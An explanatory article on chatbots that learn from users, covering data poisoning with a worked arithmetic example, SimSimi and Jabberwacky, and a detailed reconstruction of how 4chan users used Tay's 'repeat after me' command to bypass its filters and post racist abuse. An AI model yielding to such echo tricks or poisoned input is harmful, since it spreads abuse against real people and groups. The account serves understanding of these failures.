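# Microsoft Tay and Meta BlenderBot 3: what happened when chatbots were set to learn from the public

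## What does it mean for a chatbot to learn from its users?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, put on a public website in August 2022 to gather conversations and ratings for later training, with defences against hostile users. People cite both cases to explain why companies do not let today's chatbots learn live from whatever the public types. However, Microsoft never disclosed how far users had changed Tay's stored language, as opposed to making it echo them, and Meta never updated BlenderBot 3 live, but collected conversations first and trained on them afterwards. These distinctions depend on what "learning" means, because a user's words can affect a chatbot in several ways, some of which have no effect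 on the next user's conversation.

### Where a user's words end up

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia. (It is Canberra.)

A modern chatbot produces each reply from a stretch of text, called the context, that normally includes the conversation so far. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for the capital two messages later, the chatbot may well answer Sydney, because the false claim is still in the context. The effect ends with the conversation, or earlier if the conversation grows so long that its beginning drops out of the context. On a public platform other people may read the wrong answer, but the system that produced it has not changed.

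Some systems also have persistent memory, where the software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT, one for details that a user has asked it to keep and one that lets it draw on past chats. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which compiles memories from the chat history in the background, so ChatGPT can now save a remark without being asked. These notes last until somebody removes or replaces them, and OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The notes affect only the user whose account holds them, who could encounter Sydney again months later.

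The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. They change during training but not during ordinary use. Since all users usually share the same weights, a change affects everyone and lasts until the developer trains the model again or restores an older copy. Removing the effect of a single example is hard because training blends it with many others, so an engineer can't find a particular sentence in the weights and delete it.

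Older chatbots often took their replies from a shared database of sentences. Adding a sentence to the database, like changing a model's weights, can affect what any user receives, but the operator can search for the sentence and delete it.

A user's chats and private saved memories can also contribute to later changes in a model's weights. If a ChatGPT user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may use both to improve its models. How soon that could happen, and what checks come first, depends on how the developer trains its models.

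### One message, learned live or learned later

Online learning means updating a system continuously while people use it, so that each new input can change its later behaviour. For example, if a user wrongly types that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the system adjusts its weights or adds the sentence to its database within seconds or minutes. Another user who asks about Australia soon afterwards may then be told that the capital is Sydney. Nobody has read the first user's message or tested the updated system, which is only minutes old.

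Under batch retraining, the developer collects data over a period, then trains and tests a new version before releasing it. The same message goes into a log, and the chatbot still tells the stranger Canberra. Some weeks later, engineers remove what their filters catch from the log, perhaps pay people to grade a sample, and train a new version on the rest. They compare it with the old one on a set of test questions, and if it now answers Sydney, they can drop it before release. The delay gives them time to catch the false claim, though it may still slip through because filters miss things and tests cover only what somebody thought to ask.

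People use the terms "online training" and "continual learning" in different ways. In Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, "online training" includes both frequent retraining and continuous updating. Google lists being able to verify a model before release as an advantage of offline training. It tells developers who train continuously to monitor the process and be able to return to an earlier snapshot in case corrupted input gets in. Researchers also use "continual learning" for work that never updates a model live. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, uses the term for successive rounds of batch retraining. The researchers collected conversations with one set of bots, trained new bots on them, and had people talk to the new bots to collect more.

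### What a system can take as a lesson

The oldest signal a chatbot can learn from is the user's own language. In casual chat, either party could have said either line, so a person's reply to the bot can serve as an example of what the bot might say in the same position. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding chatbot" this way. After each message, the chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was and, if the estimate passed a threshold, saved the partner's reply as an example to imitate. It did not save its own lines, because training on those made it worse. Copying needs no extra effort from the user, but the bot can pick up the user's manners as well as their grammar.

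A rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, takes one click but doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would judge a reply good or bad and can then label far more replies than people rated. Xu and colleagues tried using theirs to pick the best of several candidate replies and to choose examples for further training.

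Written corrections contain more information but are harder to use. When the self-feeding chatbot predicted that it had annoyed someone, it asked what it should have said. Of 200 answers that Hancock and colleagues sampled, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word. The others phrased a suggestion as advice ("you could say..."), gave an instruction, or listed several options. Xu and colleagues asked people to identify which part of the system was at fault, for example by supplying a better search query. Training on these corrections helped more than training on ratings or free comments, though both of those also helped.

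Developers can also pay reviewers to judge conversations they took no part in. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers assess each conversation, and counted the bot's task as complete only if at least two said it was. Independent reviewers make it harder for one careless or malicious person to decide what counts as good, but they cost money and have to guess what the user wanted.

Even sincere feedback may not apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections that people had made in passing during real conversations with chatbots. One person asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. That remark belongs in the conversation's context or in persistent memory, because training on it could push the model toward vegan recipes for everyone who asks for pasta.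 A model classified only 47.9% of the comments as applying to every user who asked the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of its classifications in a sample of 165.

Researchers disagree about how much such passing remarks are worth. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of the feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the poor results to the automated judges that researchers use to compare answers. In their tests on real conversations, seeing the user's comment raised the share of faults that a large model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share that a small model fixed from 26% to 53%. Yet when only the version written with the comment had fixed the fault, the judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for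 the small one. The repair rates are rough, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automated grading of real conversations. The experiment also supplied the comments as context for a revision, so it shows that they contain useful information but not that a model improves when developers train on them.

### Data poisoning, with a worked example

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into the material a system learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published a standard terminology for such attacks, and National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* summarises the relevant category as "adversarial manipulation of training data". It lists separately the attacks that feed a finished system hostile input to make it misbehave. Talking a chatbot into one vile reply is an attack of this second type, and it becomes poisoning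 only if the system then learns from the exchange.

A very simple bot shows why a few people can have so much influence. It stores every phrase it receives on a topic and repeats one at random when the topic comes up, so a phrase sent twice as often is twice as likely to be repeated. If a thousand ordinary users send it two messages each on a topic, and fifty coordinated accounts send forty each, both groups supply 2,000 messages, and the bot is as likely to repeat a message from the fifty accounts as one from the thousand users.

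| | Accounts | Messages each | Phrases stored | Share of phrases | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 50% | 95.2% |
| Coordinated accounts | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 50% | 4.8% |

Under 5% of the users now supply half of what the bot says. Someone who exchanges five messages with it has about a 97% chance of getting at least one hostile phrase. In general, if *n* ordinary users send *a* messages each and *m* hostile accounts send *b* each, the hostile share of messages is *mb* / (*na* + *mb*). The attackers can raise *b* as far as their patience or software allows.

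If the bot counts each user once, however much they send, the hostile share falls back to 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%, and the chance of a hostile phrase in five replies falls to about 22%. The attackers would then need 1,000 accounts to get back to half. This is the simplest method of weighting users, and some others weight them by how much trust they have earned. Counting each user once works less well on obscure topics. If only 100 ordinary users ever mention a subject, once each, the 50 hostile accounts supply 95% of the phrases about it when the bot counts messages and a third when it counts users.

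A trained model does not draw phrases from a bag, so these percentages do not carry over to one, but the general worry still applies. In slides for a 2025 NIST presentation, Vassilev wrote that an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001% of the data to cause failures.

### Chatbots that learned from the public before Tay

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, worked much like the toy bot. In Han's interview *Choi Jeonghoe, CEO of Simsimi* (Asia Economy, 2023), Choi said he started with a marketing robot for his online bedding business and gave it about 500 words. As more people talked to it, he let them teach it directly. A user typed in a message and a reply, and anyone who later sent that message could get that reply. The bot did not learn from ordinary conversation. It searched its database and gave a random stored response, according to The Next Web's *This obscure Korean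 bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016).

In early 2012 SimSimi became a hit in Thailand, where users taught it to swear and insult politicians. Five years later the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* reported that Thailand had banned it, but three reports from 2012 describe milder measures and don't mention a ban. According to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*, ministers wanted the developer to remove rude replies, and one threatened to prosecute users who posted libellous ones, even if the program had generated the text. The developer agreed to delete a list of Thai curse words, according to PRI (2012), and Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) also reported that the company complied with the authorities.

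In 2017, schoolchildren in Ireland used SimSimi's teaching feature to attach abuse to one another's names. A campaigner explained in TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* that if someone teaches the bot a reply to a person's name, everyone who types the name will see it. A word list could not deal with this, because a cruel sentence about a classmate need not contain a curse word. SimSimi stopped answering in Ireland within days of the complaints.

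Jabberwacky, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, went online in 1997 and learned without users having to press a teaching button. It added what they typed to a database and chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with past ones. De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, call it "essentially a mirror of its audience". It often claimed to be human because most of the people who had talked to it had made the same claim. In the paper's sample of conversations from one day in November 2004, insults and obscenities made up about 10% of the word stems analysed, and 11% of the English conversations were mainly about hard-core sex. Jabberwacky stayed fairly polite because the system filtered out most of this material. In 2008 Carpenter launched a successor, Cleverbot, which also drew its replies from what earlier users had typed.

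### Why developers wanted the public's conversations

Despite users like these, developers wanted chatbots to learn from the public, largely to save money. They usually trained chatbots on conversations scraped from the web or written by paid workers, and Hancock and colleagues complained that such data was expensive to collect in quantity or unlike the conversations a released bot would have. Conversations after release are plentiful, cheap and about whatever users care about. Hancock and colleagues' experiments used roughly as many examples from after release as from before, but they expected the later kind to outnumber the earlier by a hundred to one or more over a bot's lifetime. Xu and colleagues hoped that bots would also learn entirely new skills that users wanted. Choi valued speed. SimSimi's engine updated in real time, so it could talk about the latest news, whereas a large language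 model takes a lot of money and time to update.

The self-feeding chatbot improved no matter how much conventional training data it started with. But the people who talked to it, like those in Xu and colleagues' study, were crowdworkers paid to chat naturally. Hancock and colleagues did not inspect or clean the corrections their bot collected. They relied on the feedback not being random, so that the model could find a pattern in it. A model could also find a pattern in feedback from fifty people who had agreed to teach it the same slur.

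## What happened to Tay in March 2016?

The crowdworkers in those early experiments had agreed to chat naturally, whereas anyone could talk to Tay. Microsoft opened the bot to the public on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, puts Tay's first tweet, a "Hello World" with an emoji, at 8:14 am. The entry gives no time zone, but it is almost certainly Eastern, because Tay signed off just past midnight Eastern after about 16 hours.

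### What Microsoft promised

On launch day, Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search business had released Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, but did not reply to people there. It imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 write online. Microsoft chose this age group because they were "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the US", according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*.

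Microsoft published very little about how Tay worked. Tay's About page, quoted by OnMSFT, said its main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote additional material. Microsoft did not identify the public data or explain what kind of AI turned it into replies, so outsiders could not check how much abuse remained after filtering.

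The best-known claim about Tay, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", came from the same website. News reports usually left out the rest of the sentence, which Know Your Meme gives as "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Tay would use a person's nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status, and Vanian reported that it would record conversations to tailor its language to particular people, which suggests persistent memory. However, Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, made the same promise before the release without mentioning personalisation, and many people understood the promise to mean that Tay would learn from everyone and change how it talked to everyone. Microsoft did not specify which kind of learning it meant, or whether it meant both.

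Tay had some safeguards. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared answers on sensitive political topics, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. If a bot recognises a topic and gives a prewritten answer, neither its training data nor its earlier users can affect the wording, but this only works for topics that somebody has anticipated.

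Accounts differ on whether Tay also screened for offensive words. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that Microsoft had apparently not filtered slurs or common expletives. But sources at Microsoft told reporters that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The insiders were in a better position to know, and one exchange in the BuzzFeed article suggests that Tay had some protection. When a user tried to draw it into an anti-Semitic remark, Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then used the echo command, which made Tay post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Text supplied this way seems to have bypassed any checks on Tay's own replies.

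### How users found the echo command

Tay spent its first hours mostly making jokes. Vanian's article, published at 2:46 pm Eastern, describes a sarcastic bot that called its creators its parents and hinted that it liked marijuana. The article doesn't mention any abuse.

By then users of 4chan, an anonymous message site, had noticed Tay. At about 2 pm Eastern, somebody started a thread about the bot on /pol/, a board whose regulars enjoyed offending people. The thread drew 315 replies, according to Know Your Meme, and users filled it with screenshots of their conversations with Tay. They brought up Hitler and Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the video game industry that led to heavy online abuse of women. For several hours they seem to have tried whatever came to mind, with no sign that they knew how the bot worked.

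At about 4:50 pm Pacific time, a Twitter user noticed the echo command. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that it worked. These times come from timestamps on the public posts. The timestamps put the start of the first 4chan thread at 11 am, and Know Your Meme puts it at around 2 pm Eastern, so the timestamps must be in Pacific time. Reading them as Eastern time would place the events three hours too early.

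| Eastern time, 23–24 March | Time since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | 0 | Tay's first tweet |
| About 2 pm | Just under 6 hours | First 4chan thread |
| About 7:50 pm | 11 hours 36 minutes | A Twitter user notices the echo command |
| About 7:55 pm | 11 hours 41 minutes | Instructions appear on 4chan |
| Just past midnight | About 16 hours | Tay's last tweet |

The instructions were therefore public for only about the last quarter of Tay's run, although somebody may have used the command unnoticed before then. Once the instructions were public, people needed no skill or patience to get an offensive tweet out of Tay. Word also spread on 8chan, a similar message site, and more people joined in as they saw the results.

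### What Tay posted

The echo command let users write messages that Tay posted under its own name. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, based on a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were produced this way. Anyone who saw only the tweet or a screenshot of it could not have known that a user had written it.

Other replies came without any such instruction. During an unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. When people tweeted the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, at the bot, it praised her as a hero in one reply and denied that she was a woman in another. The Verge noted that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either phrase. Its remarks about feminism were just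 as inconsistent. Within 15 hours, it both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism.

On Wednesday, Tay sent a journalist an offensive reply that the journalist had done little to provoke, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Tay had failed to tell the journalist whether it preferred Katy Perry's music or Taylor Swift's. When the journalist then tweeted that they doubted Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry, the bot replied that Swift committed rape every day.

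Replies like these might have come from what users had typed that day, or from the public data Microsoft had used to build the bot. People still disagree about which, and it is impossible to tell from the replies alone.

It is unclear whether users dictated the words in some of Tay's most notorious tweets. One blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks, praised Hitler and used a racist insult for Barack Obama. Another called for genocide and used slurs for Black and Jewish people. News reports quoted or described both tweets, usually without the messages that had prompted them.

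### Deletions and shutdown

Microsoft's staff may have started intervening while Tay was still running. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) points to Tay's tweets about Gamergate. After users pressed Tay to support the campaign, it told one of them "i think i do". It later began answering questions about it with a couple of nearly identical replies, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

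The Post took this as a sign that the team, which included editorial staff, was steering the bot back toward what Microsoft had intended. The repetition suggests that a person wrote the line, but it doesn't show when. Microsoft could have prepared an answer on Gamergate before the launch, as it had on Eric Garner. The earlier, friendlier tweet is some evidence that Microsoft changed the bot after launch, but an unexpectedly phrased question might also have failed to trigger a prepared answer. Some of Tay's fans were convinced that Microsoft had altered it, and called this censorship.

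Just past midnight, Tay posted "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" and stopped tweeting. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets according to The Verge, or more than 95,000 according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Both figures work out to about 100 tweets a minute for 16 hours, too many for a team to read before they were posted.

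Microsoft also spent hours deleting the worst tweets. The Verge reported that this began on Thursday morning, after Tay had gone quiet, but Know Your Meme says Microsoft deleted racist tweets throughout the first day. Microsoft was still deleting tweets after sunrise on Thursday, because the one about Gervais disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it. By then people had saved screenshots of many others. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate supporters, had posted a screenshot overnight of Tay calling Quinn a whore at another user's prompting.

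Deleting the tweets removed the abuse from public view but made it harder to work out what had happened. A screenshot often leaves out the message above the tweet, where "repeat after me" would appear.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's first public explanation, emailed to reporters on Thursday, described Tay as "a machine learning project" and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that the company was "making some adjustments". Another statement, which MIT Technology Review quoted the same day, instead blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". By Friday, Microsoft was calling the incident a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Readers of this last statement might think that somebody had hacked Tay, rather than that it had learned bad habits, as the first statement implied.

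Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published the company's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), on Friday, 25 March. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay". He said the company had hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. Microsoft had put a lot of filtering in place and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions, he wrote, but he admitted that it had made a "critical oversight" about this particular attack. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values".

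The Washington Post noted that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. The echo command is the obvious candidate, since users found it, shared instructions and used it to make Tay post text it otherwise avoided. But Lee did not name it or explain whether engineers had built it as a game for the public or left it in from testing. He also did not say whether Tay stored the text it repeated for use in later replies.

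An attack through the echo command also doesn't explain the replies that nobody dictated, like the one about Gervais. Lee made a general remark that "AI systems feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests that users had some influence on what Tay said. But he gave no example of a reply that had changed because of users, and he didn't describe how Tay learned or how quickly.

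### The return on 30 March

Tay started tweeting again at about 3 am Eastern on Wednesday, 30 March, five days after the apology, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. It posted a joke about smoking drugs in front of the police, then repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest".

This was presumably a stock reply for people who sent messages faster than Tay could handle. International Business Times explained that Tay kept repeating it because Tay put its own Twitter handle at the start of each message, so every tweet was also addressed to itself. It answered each of these tweets with the same sentence, again starting with its handle. Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, or between four and five a second. That is nearly three times its average rate on launch day.

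Tay had a little over 50,000 Twitter followers by the day after its launch. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) put the number at more than 200,000 when Tay returned. Its messages took over its followers' feeds until Microsoft stopped the bot and made the account private.

Alphr's *Microsoft briefly reinstates Tay* (2016) quotes a Microsoft statement that Tay was "inadvertently activated on Twitter" during testing. Users had not taught the bot to loop, and the loop needed no input from them once it started. Microsoft never brought Tay back after that, and released a more guarded successor, Zo, in December.

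## Did Twitter users really retrain Tay?

On the day Microsoft took Tay offline, a Twitter user named Gerry Mellor posted screenshots of its tweets and wrote that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. The Verge put his post near the top of its report, and many people still tell his version of the story, in which Twitter users taught Tay to be racist.

The public evidence shows that users got Tay to post racist text and dictated many of the worst tweets word for word, but it doesn't establish that they retrained it. The people who analysed Tay's output most closely did not trace any reply to something a different user had typed earlier that day. Journalists disagreed from the start about whether Tay had learned from users. Snopes (2016) wrote that Tay had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something, while Quartz's *Microsoft's AI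 millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users, since many of them had goaded it into particular remarks.

### Three explanations

Each of the main explanations for Tay's offensive tweets would leave different traces in a full record of its conversations.

| Explanation | Where the words came from | What a full record would show |
|---|---|---|
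| Echo | The user in the same exchange, who dictated them | "Repeat after me" just before the tweet, and no later reuse of the text |
| Absorption | Other users, earlier that day | Matching phrases in earlier messages to Tay, and more offensive replies as the day went on |
| Earlier contamination | Public data that Microsoft collected before the launch | Matching phrases in posts from before 23 March, and a risk of offensive replies from the first minute |

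All three could be true of different tweets. People can also easily mistake the effect of context for absorption. If a user steered Tay toward an ugly answer with a few leading messages, a screenshot of only the last reply would look as though Tay had learned to give that answer.

### Tweets that users dictated

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that the abuse of Tay had nothing to do with learning. When he looked at the threads above offensive tweets, he almost always found a user telling Tay to repeat something. The users left these instructions up but posted screenshots of only Tay's reply. Ottenheimer compared this to playing back a recording of your own voice and announcing that the tape recorder is alive.

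Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets, but he published only a small sample, which he called non-random, so readers can't tell how many exceptions he found. He also quoted The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but ended the quotation just before The Verge pointed out that some of Tay's weirder remarks had come out unprompted.

Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) printed the tweet that called for genocide and said a user had probably dictated it. The article added that users had dictated some of the offensive tweets, but not all. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, was reluctant to accept that some were not dictated. He noted on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), that Business Insider seemed to have used pictures posted by trolls, which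 might leave out the user's command.

Thomas also tried to find out why Tay had an echo command. He thought an engineer must have written it as a separate rule, because a program built for small talk wouldn't otherwise follow commands. Today's chatbots can repeat a sentence on request without a special rule, but a bot that picks its replies from stored sentences would need one to repeat a sentence it hasn't stored.

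In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas suggested that Microsoft had taken the "repeat after me" rule from ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on handwritten rules, or from something similar. A set of rules derived from a 2001 version of ALICE did include the phrase, but the scripted answer was a refusal to play word games. A web version of ALICE answered the phrase with three dots, and echoed Thomas only when he typed "repeat this" instead. Ottenheimer cited this work as "scientific proof" that users had not compromised Tay's AI, but Thomas called it an inference, and had warned in his earlier post that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

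Even if Thomas was right, a handwritten rule could either discard a sentence after posting it or save a copy for later use.

### The case for absorption

Many people believed that Tay saved the phrases users dictated to it. PCWorld reported the theory that Tay would "learn" a phrase by repeating it and add it to its vocabulary. Thomas agreed at first. In his first post, on 25 March, he wrote that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix them, and that trolls reinforced them by continuing to talk to it. Later that day he looked for cases in which Tay had reused dictated text, found none, and added a note saying that he now thought the paragraph was wrong. His search was informal, and Microsoft had already deleted many tweets, so he could have missed some.

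Others inferred from Microsoft's promises that Tay had absorbed what users told it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quoted one of Tay's developers as saying that the more you talked to Tay, the smarter it got "in terms of how she can speak to you". Walker concluded that Tay drew on racist remarks from some users when it answered others. But this promise, like the one on Tay's website, could have meant that Tay would personalise its replies to each user.

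To absorb language from its users, Tay needed a common store of language. CNNMoney (2016) described Tay as "one central program" that picked up new language as people talked to it. NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) said that Tay watched what people said on the internet and repeated it. But NPR also reported that Microsoft had declined to discuss how it had written Tay's algorithm, so it is unclear how NPR knew that Tay worked this way.

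Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gave a more technical version in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. He wrote that Microsoft designed Tay to put text from its users into both its personal replies and its tweets. He objected to calling this learning because he thought the software only recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words. IEEE Spectrum's 2019 account also presented Tay as having absorbed its users' language. Hammond's description is plausible, and many earlier chatbots worked roughly this way, but he didn't cite any Microsoft document or give an example of a phrase that Tay had taken from one user and repeated to another.

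The best evidence that Tay absorbed what users told it may be Microsoft's first statement, which said that as Tay learned, some of its responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". The statement carries some weight because whoever wrote it could have asked the engineers. But that description also fits tweets that users dictated to Tay, and by the next day the company was blaming an attack that exploited a vulnerability.

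If Tay absorbed language within minutes, hostile users should have changed its replies during the afternoon, before they discovered the echo command. Thomas read the 4chan threads from those hours and concluded that the trolls had got plenty of laughs but had not poisoned Tay. This is only weak evidence against quick absorption, because 4chan users posted the exchanges that amused them and Thomas did not have a complete set of replies.

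### Material from before the launch

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity thought Tay was already toxic when Microsoft released it. In *TayAndYou* (2016), he showed that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He expected most of the replies that had attracted attention, clever or offensive, to be near-copies of old posts.

Tay could evidently reproduce text from before its launch. But Merity's example was a joke, and he didn't count how many of Tay's offensive replies also matched older text. His argument about those replies depends on how well Microsoft had cleaned its public data. If Tay's stock of old tweets included jokes, it presumably included racist tweets too, unless the filters caught them all.

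Merity guessed that Tay used a neural network that composed replies word by word and had memorised some of its training examples. A database of old replies would explain the duplicate more simply. Merity wrote that in either case it was "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning.

Tay's quiet first hours are weak evidence against earlier contamination. A bot that chooses replies to suit the question may never use a hateful sentence until somebody brings up Hitler, and few people had a reason to do that before the 4chan thread began.

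Merity also described a weakness that fits none of the three explanations. Tay had only a few phrases for commenting on faces in photographs, so a user could pick a photograph that made a harmless phrase offensive. The user didn't have to teach Tay anything or find anything hateful in its data.

### The replies nobody dictated

According to The Washington Post, when a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Ingram also counted Tay's Holocaust denial among its responses to users' questions. Unless the screenshots omit an instruction, the echo command did not produce this answer.

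Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up" has several possible explanations. Tay could have picked it up from users, who had been writing to it about Hitler since the afternoon, or from Holocaust deniers, who had been active online for years. Earlier messages in the same conversation could also have steered the answer. The words may not even have been about the Holocaust originally. "It was made up" would be a reasonable reply to a question about a ghost story or a celebrity rumour, and software that matched questions by their general form could have attached it to any event.

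The reply about Ricky Gervais is better documented. Thomas found the thread in Google's cached copy of Twitter and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before Tay's claim that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The user had been making small talk, so the context probably did not lead Tay to Hitler either. Ottenheimer dismissed the exchange as one of a couple of illogical sequences from nearly 100,000 tweets. He was right that we can learn little about the typical offensive tweet from such examples, but this one shows that Tay could bring up Hitler without anyone dictating it.

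Thomas read the reply as an ordinary mistake by software that combines associated words. If the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, he suggested, Tay might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. On this reading, Tay's data linked Hitler with atheism. People were arguing online about Hitler's religious beliefs long before Tay existed, which makes it more likely that the link was already in the data, but a user could also have raised the subject with Tay that day. To tell which happened, somebody would have to find the parts of the sentence in an old post or in an earlier message to Tay.

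Tay made contradictory remarks about feminism and Caitlyn Jenner, which users did not dictate either. The contradictions suggest that nobody had converted it to a consistent set of views, but they don't show where it got the remarks, because a bot that draws on many people's sentences will contradict itself whether it collected them that afternoon or over several years. If Tay was absorbing hostility from users, its hostile replies should have become more common as hostile messages accumulated, even when users asked the same questions. Anybody with all of Tay's tweets, their times and the messages that prompted them could check for this.

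### What Microsoft never published

Microsoft has not released those logs. It also never published Tay's architecture, which would show whether Tay looked up old sentences or composed new ones, or its update rule, which would show what a user's message changed and how soon. Quartz reported that Microsoft had blocked users who prompted offensive tweets, so the company must have had usable records linking at least some of those tweets to the accounts responsible.

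A chatbot's logs can show whether users taught it to make offensive remarks. Thomas quoted a programmer whose own chatbot went "casually racist" a day or two after it was activated. Using the logs, the programmer traced the bot's hostility toward Asians to one vitriolic person. The programmer left the bot running, and after a few months of other conversations it made racist remarks less often but had not stopped. Hammond hoped that Tay would return and explain the source of every tweet in a public question-and-answer session, but Microsoft has not given any such explanation.

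### What XiaoIce's design suggests about Tay

The nearest substitute for an account of Tay is Microsoft's account of XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose success it hoped to repeat with Tay. Two months before Tay's launch, Yongdong Wang, who led the group behind XiaoIce, described the chatbot in *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Nautilus, 2016) as a big data project on top of the Bing search engine. He reasoned that when two people chat, others may already have had a similar conversation, and the software just has to find it.

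Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explained the process in more detail. If XiaoIce has mentioned a song called "The Time Machine" and the user writes, "Never heard of that?", XiaoIce replaces "that" with the title so that the message makes sense by itself. It then retrieves up to 400 possible answers from a database of messages paired with replies. A neural network trained on the same database composes up to 20 more, which helps with subjects the database doesn't cover. XiaoIce can also use sentences from public lectures and news articles. Finally, it ranks the candidates and chooses one.

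Microsoft collected the paired messages from human conversations on social networks, forums and news comments and, after XiaoIce's launch in May 2014, from XiaoIce's own conversations with users. Wang wrote that XiaoIce's conversations supplied 26% of the data in the core chat software by January 2016. By May 2018 they had supplied more than 30 billion pairs, and XiaoIce was retrieving 70% of its responses from them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of stored data and the second is a share of responses, but XiaoIce clearly came to rely heavily on its own chats.

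It is unclear from Zhou and colleagues' description of the database whether XiaoIce repeated one user's words to another. If each stored pair consisted of a user's message and XiaoIce's reply, XiaoIce would reuse its own reply when another user wrote something similar, and the first user's message would only help the software find that reply. If Microsoft also stored pairs consisting of a XiaoIce message and a user's answer, XiaoIce could repeat that user's words to someone else.

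In a 2015 Digital Trends article, Tumbokon quoted a Microsoft program manager in Beijing as saying that the company deleted all user data. This is hard to reconcile with a database of 30 billion pairs. Perhaps he meant only data that identified a person, which Zhou and colleagues said they removed, or perhaps the policy changed.

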